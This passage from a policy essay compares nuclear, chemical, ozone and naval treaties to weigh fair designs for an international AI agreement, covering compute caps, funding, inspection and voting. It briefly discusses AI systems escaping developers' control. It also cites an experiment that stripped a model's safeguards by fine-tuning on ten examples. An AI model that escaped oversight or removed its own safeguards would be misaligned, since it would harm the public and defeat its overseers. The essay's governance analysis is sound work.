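Journalists and academics have drawn the nuclear comparison that governments have avoided. A Pakistani magazine article, *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), begins with President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology and asks whether poorer countries will own AI or rent it. *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (Mithun MK, 2026) supports a temporary, verified pause but insists that American and Chinese companies must not use it to preserve their lead. The article does not mention the NPT, but Brazil's Araújo Castro made the same objection to the superpowers in the early 1970s.

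*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one, Boudreaux and colleagues discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. They conclude that the Soviet Union refused because it thought the plan would cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. In another, O'Keefe proposes "Chips for Peace", in which members would regulate their own AI, share its benefits and restrict the supply of chips to countries that stayed out.

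These works are evidence that the charge is easy to make, but we cannot tell from them which governments would make it, or whether those governments would mean it as more than a bargaining position.

### Would the charge be fairer against AI limits?

V. C. Trivedi could tolerate an apartheid in weapons but not in peaceful technology, and by that standard unequal limits on AI would be worse than the NPT. Warheads have no civilian use, but the same advanced AI model can help someone design a vaccine or break into a bank. A treaty that stopped India from building such a model would therefore also deny it the civilian benefits.

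Those benefits matter most to countries that are short of doctors, teachers and engineers. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reports that developing countries hope AI will let them skip stages of technological development. They may be too hopeful, but few governments ever hoped for as much from peaceful nuclear explosions.

Access to AI computing power is also already unequal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud centres with AI chips in only 30 countries. China and the United States had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. The paper also cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Delegates at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 warned about this concentration (Chen, 2026, *China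 AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). The NPT was likewise written after five states had the bomb. But a state that is behind can try to catch up unless a treaty makes its position permanent.

Older AI spreads as warheads never did. The price of running a system about as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, replies that running someone else's model cheaply is different from being able to build one. A country that depends on a foreign service sends its data abroad and can lose access overnight.

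In June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Commerce Department. China Daily (2026) reported that users in Europe were among those who lost access. The European Commission responded by repeating that Europe was not a security risk.

The charge is weaker when the danger is an AI system escaping its developers' control, because a country cannot deter such a system by building another like it. Jaswant Singh asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India, and states might ask the same question about a rival's military AI. A leading state also has a selfish reason to accept the limit it wants for others, since an escaped system may harm its owner first. It has much less selfish reason to give up a well-guarded warhead.

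Joseph Nye's defence of the NPT, that an unequal order may be safer for everybody, also works out differently for AI. Suppose that every developer of the most advanced AI runs a 1 per cent risk each year of losing control of a system disastrously, and that these risks are independent. With *n* developers, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − 0.99^*n*.

The risk is about 10 per cent with ten developers and 2 per cent with two. The excluded states would be safer with two developers than with ten, and safer still if nobody built such systems. On these assumptions, Nye's argument favours limiting development to a few states over leaving it unrestricted, but it favours an equal limit that everyone obeys over either.

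The argument persuades only people who believe in the danger. In 1968 nobody doubted that a nuclear bomb could destroy a city. According to Hatz, AI differs from nuclear technology partly in that people disagree about its risks, private companies play the leading role, and what those companies do is hard to detect. Nigeria's government would be giving up something it values to prevent a disaster it considers unproven, at the request of states whose companies are still building the systems in question.

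### Would leading states give anything up?

Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, is doubtful. He argues that past treaties between two powers succeeded when the parties were roughly equal, or when one decided it could not win and should settle. By his account, some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead over China, now six to twelve months, to as much as two years before they negotiate, so that Beijing accepts a deal for fear of a worse one later.

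That strategy might produce an agreement, but it would also increase the advantage that the agreement would then preserve. Mahmood's rule covers treaties between two rivals, but most of the states that would make the charge are not rivals of the United States. They have little to offer a leading state except their signatures and their cooperation in enforcement. The non-nuclear states were in a similar position in 1968, and they got Article VI in return for their votes.

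### One rule for all, with dates for destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids every party to make, keep or use chemical weapons. States that had them had to destroy 1 per cent of their most dangerous stocks within three years, 20 per cent within five, 45 per cent within seven and everything within ten. The parties could extend the last deadline, but to no later than 2012. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

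India joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, admitted to a stock of chemical weapons it had denied having, and destroyed it by 2009. This is the best evidence that India's demand for equal treatment was more than an excuse. But India kept the option of having nuclear weapons throughout, so it gave up much less than it would have under an equal nuclear treaty.

Similar terms in the NPT would have replaced the duty to negotiate with a timetable for disarmament, and the two classes of state would have disappeared once the last warhead was destroyed. The deadlines would have been useful even to states that expected the superpowers to miss them, because a missed deadline is easy to see. In 2013 the United States and Russia were clearly late in destroying their chemical weapons, whereas lawyers still argue about whether anyone has broken Article VI. But the superpowers would certainly have refused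 such terms. They gave up chemical weapons only when these had lost much of their military value and nuclear weapons could still deter an attack.

An AI treaty could set a date for switching off the models that exceed its cap. At the rate of improvement Epoch AI estimates, for example, the model of a state with a 300-fold lead in computation would be only about 11 times ahead of the best lawful new model after three years. The state would lose much less by switching off its old model then than on the day it signed.

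Leading states might still refuse, because they would rely on their old models and could not rule out that a rival had kept a copy of its own. Smaller states would worry that a leading state would keep extending the date. The treaty could require a vote on each extension and exclude the owners of old models from voting.

### Later deadlines and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It gave developing countries ten more years than rich ones to comply. India and China stayed out at first because they wanted help to pay for substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund paid for by rich countries, and India and China then joined the protocol. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Rich and developing countries each have seven seats on the committee that runs it.

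A later deadline would not have worked in the NPT, because it would have let India build a bomb lawfully while the nuclear powers disarmed, and it could have set off a rush to test before the date. A fund for civil nuclear energy would have been more useful, especially to countries like Brazil that gave up the bomb and wanted reactors. But it would not have satisfied India, whose ambassador said nobody wanted compensation.

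Extra time would not help poorer states much under an AI agreement either. Most have too few chips to use it, and any that did use it would be building the systems the agreement was supposed to prevent.

Money would help, particularly alongside a compute cap. At Scher and colleagues' price for 2025, a thousand Nvidia H100 chips cost about $31 million. The fund could supply that many to each of a hundred countries for about $3.1 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Each country could then train a model at the cap in about twelve days. Without a cap, equality would mean matching the world's largest data centres, which no fund could pay for in a hundred countries.

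Leading states might object that they were paying to spread the hardware needed to break the treaty. Putting the chips in monitored buildings could address this, but a recipient would resent it if the donors' chips were not monitored in the same way. Governments would also argue over who should pay. China still counts as a developing country under the Montreal Protocol, but it could hardly expect help from an AI fund while it had the world's second-largest computing capacity.

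### Fixed shares

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American figure and got 60. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new bases in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan safer near home than its tonnage alone would have.

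The treaty stopped an expensive race in battleships, though Finke notes that several parties later violated at least its spirit. Many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a mark of inferiority. Japan asked for an equal limit in 1934, and Britain and the United States refused. In December of that year, Japan gave notice that it was ending the treaty. One state's notice was enough to end it for everyone after two years, so the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

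Fixed shares for the five nuclear-weapon states would have put a ceiling on their arsenals, which is the most conspicuous thing the NPT lacks. Giving every state a share would have been a disaster, because India, Brazil and perhaps dozens of others would have been legally entitled to nuclear weapons. AI chips are different because they have peaceful uses, and even a small share is worth having. But governments would have to agree on a basis for the shares, such as population or economic output, and the choice would greatly affect how much each state receives. The figures below are approximate.

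| Basis for the shares | United States | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power in large AI clusters today | 75% | 15% | Part of the remaining 10% |
| Economic output | 26% | 17% | 4% |
| Population | 4% | 17% | 18% |

The United States would refuse shares based on population, and India would see shares based on present computing power as a repeat of the NPT. Shares based on economic output are a possible compromise, but the United States would still have to give up about two-thirds of its present share. India would also expect the shares to be revised regularly as its economy grew. Japan's example suggests that a rising power will tolerate a low share for a while if it gets something else in return, but only until it thinks it can do better alone.

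### Expiry unless renewed

Indonesia's 1995 proposal to extend the NPT for successive periods would have reopened discussion of the two classes in 2020. Finke considers a fixed term for an AI agreement easy to verify and well supported by precedent, but warns that developers who expect the agreement to end could spend its last months preparing for a burst of development.

Expiry would also give excluded states less leverage under an AI agreement than under the NPT. The United States badly wanted to prevent Brazil from building a bomb, which Brazil could have done if the NPT had lapsed. But the United States has the most chips, so it would benefit first and most if a compute cap lapsed, and an excluded state could hardly threaten it by withholding a vote for renewal.

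A better version would separate the cap from the privileges. The cap could continue until the members voted to lift it, but the right to keep old models and any special powers over the rules would expire after five years unless the other members renewed them. The NPT's critics would have welcomed such a clause in 1995. Leading states would dislike it for the same reason, and might agree only if they expected their old models to be nearly worthless by then.

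### Equal inspection

Leading states have accepted limited inspection before. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to international inspectors, so that West Germany and others could not say that inspection put only their industries at a disadvantage. The offer was voluntary, and it became the model for the five nuclear-weapon states' inspection arrangements today. If the NPT had made such inspections compulsory, it would have removed one grievance with little military disadvantage to those states.

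Inspecting AI would be more intrusive than inspecting nuclear facilities because developers do not divide AI into civil and military plants. At the Security Council in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for verification systems through which states could assess the most capable models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). Gomes suggests chips that produce a trustworthy record of their own use, overseen by an international body. This would reduce the need for on-site inspectors who might steal a company's secrets. But at present, an American company would probably design the chips and hold the keys.

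Finke mentions an arrangement that would share this power. The members would jointly hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so any of them could halt development elsewhere by withholding its key. Brazil could then stop an American violation as easily as the United States could stop a Brazilian one. No non-nuclear state has had such a power under the NPT. The United States and China seem very unlikely to give it to Brazil, or even to each other, because a member could withhold its key in a quarrel about trade.

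### Shared access and votes

Shared access would answer the civilian complaint if users could rely on it. Anthropic's suspension of June 2026 suggests that they cannot while one government can order a company to switch the service off. Access would be more dependable if an international body controlled several copies of a model in different countries. Handing out the weights would be more dependable still, but Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A state that received the weights, or anyone who stole them, could do the same. The NPT's equivalent of shared access was fuel and reactors on fair terms, which Article IV promised without guaranteeing a supply.

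Rules are easiest to share when no state needs a privilege under them. Amodei suggested beginning with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Pakistan could accept such a ban without falling behind any other state. The ban would not settle the larger question of who may build the most powerful systems, and states would dispute that question over votes.

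If the NPT had no veto over amendments, a majority of its members could have adopted a deadline for disarmament, but the five nuclear-weapon states could have escaped it by not ratifying the amendment. Votes would matter more in an AI agreement if they could change the cap for every member.

The Montreal Protocol also offers a model for voting. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already under control if two-thirds of them vote for the change, including majorities of both the developing countries and the others. The change then binds every party. An AI agreement could similarly require separate majorities of the leading AI states and of the rest. The other states could then block a change that only the leaders wanted, and a hundred small countries could not outvote the leaders.

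Much would depend on which states counted as leading. If only the United States and China did, a majority would require both, and each would regain its veto. Adding Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which the chip supply chain depends on, would remove the veto. China would then object that three American partners could outvote it, and the United States would object that its partners could side with China.
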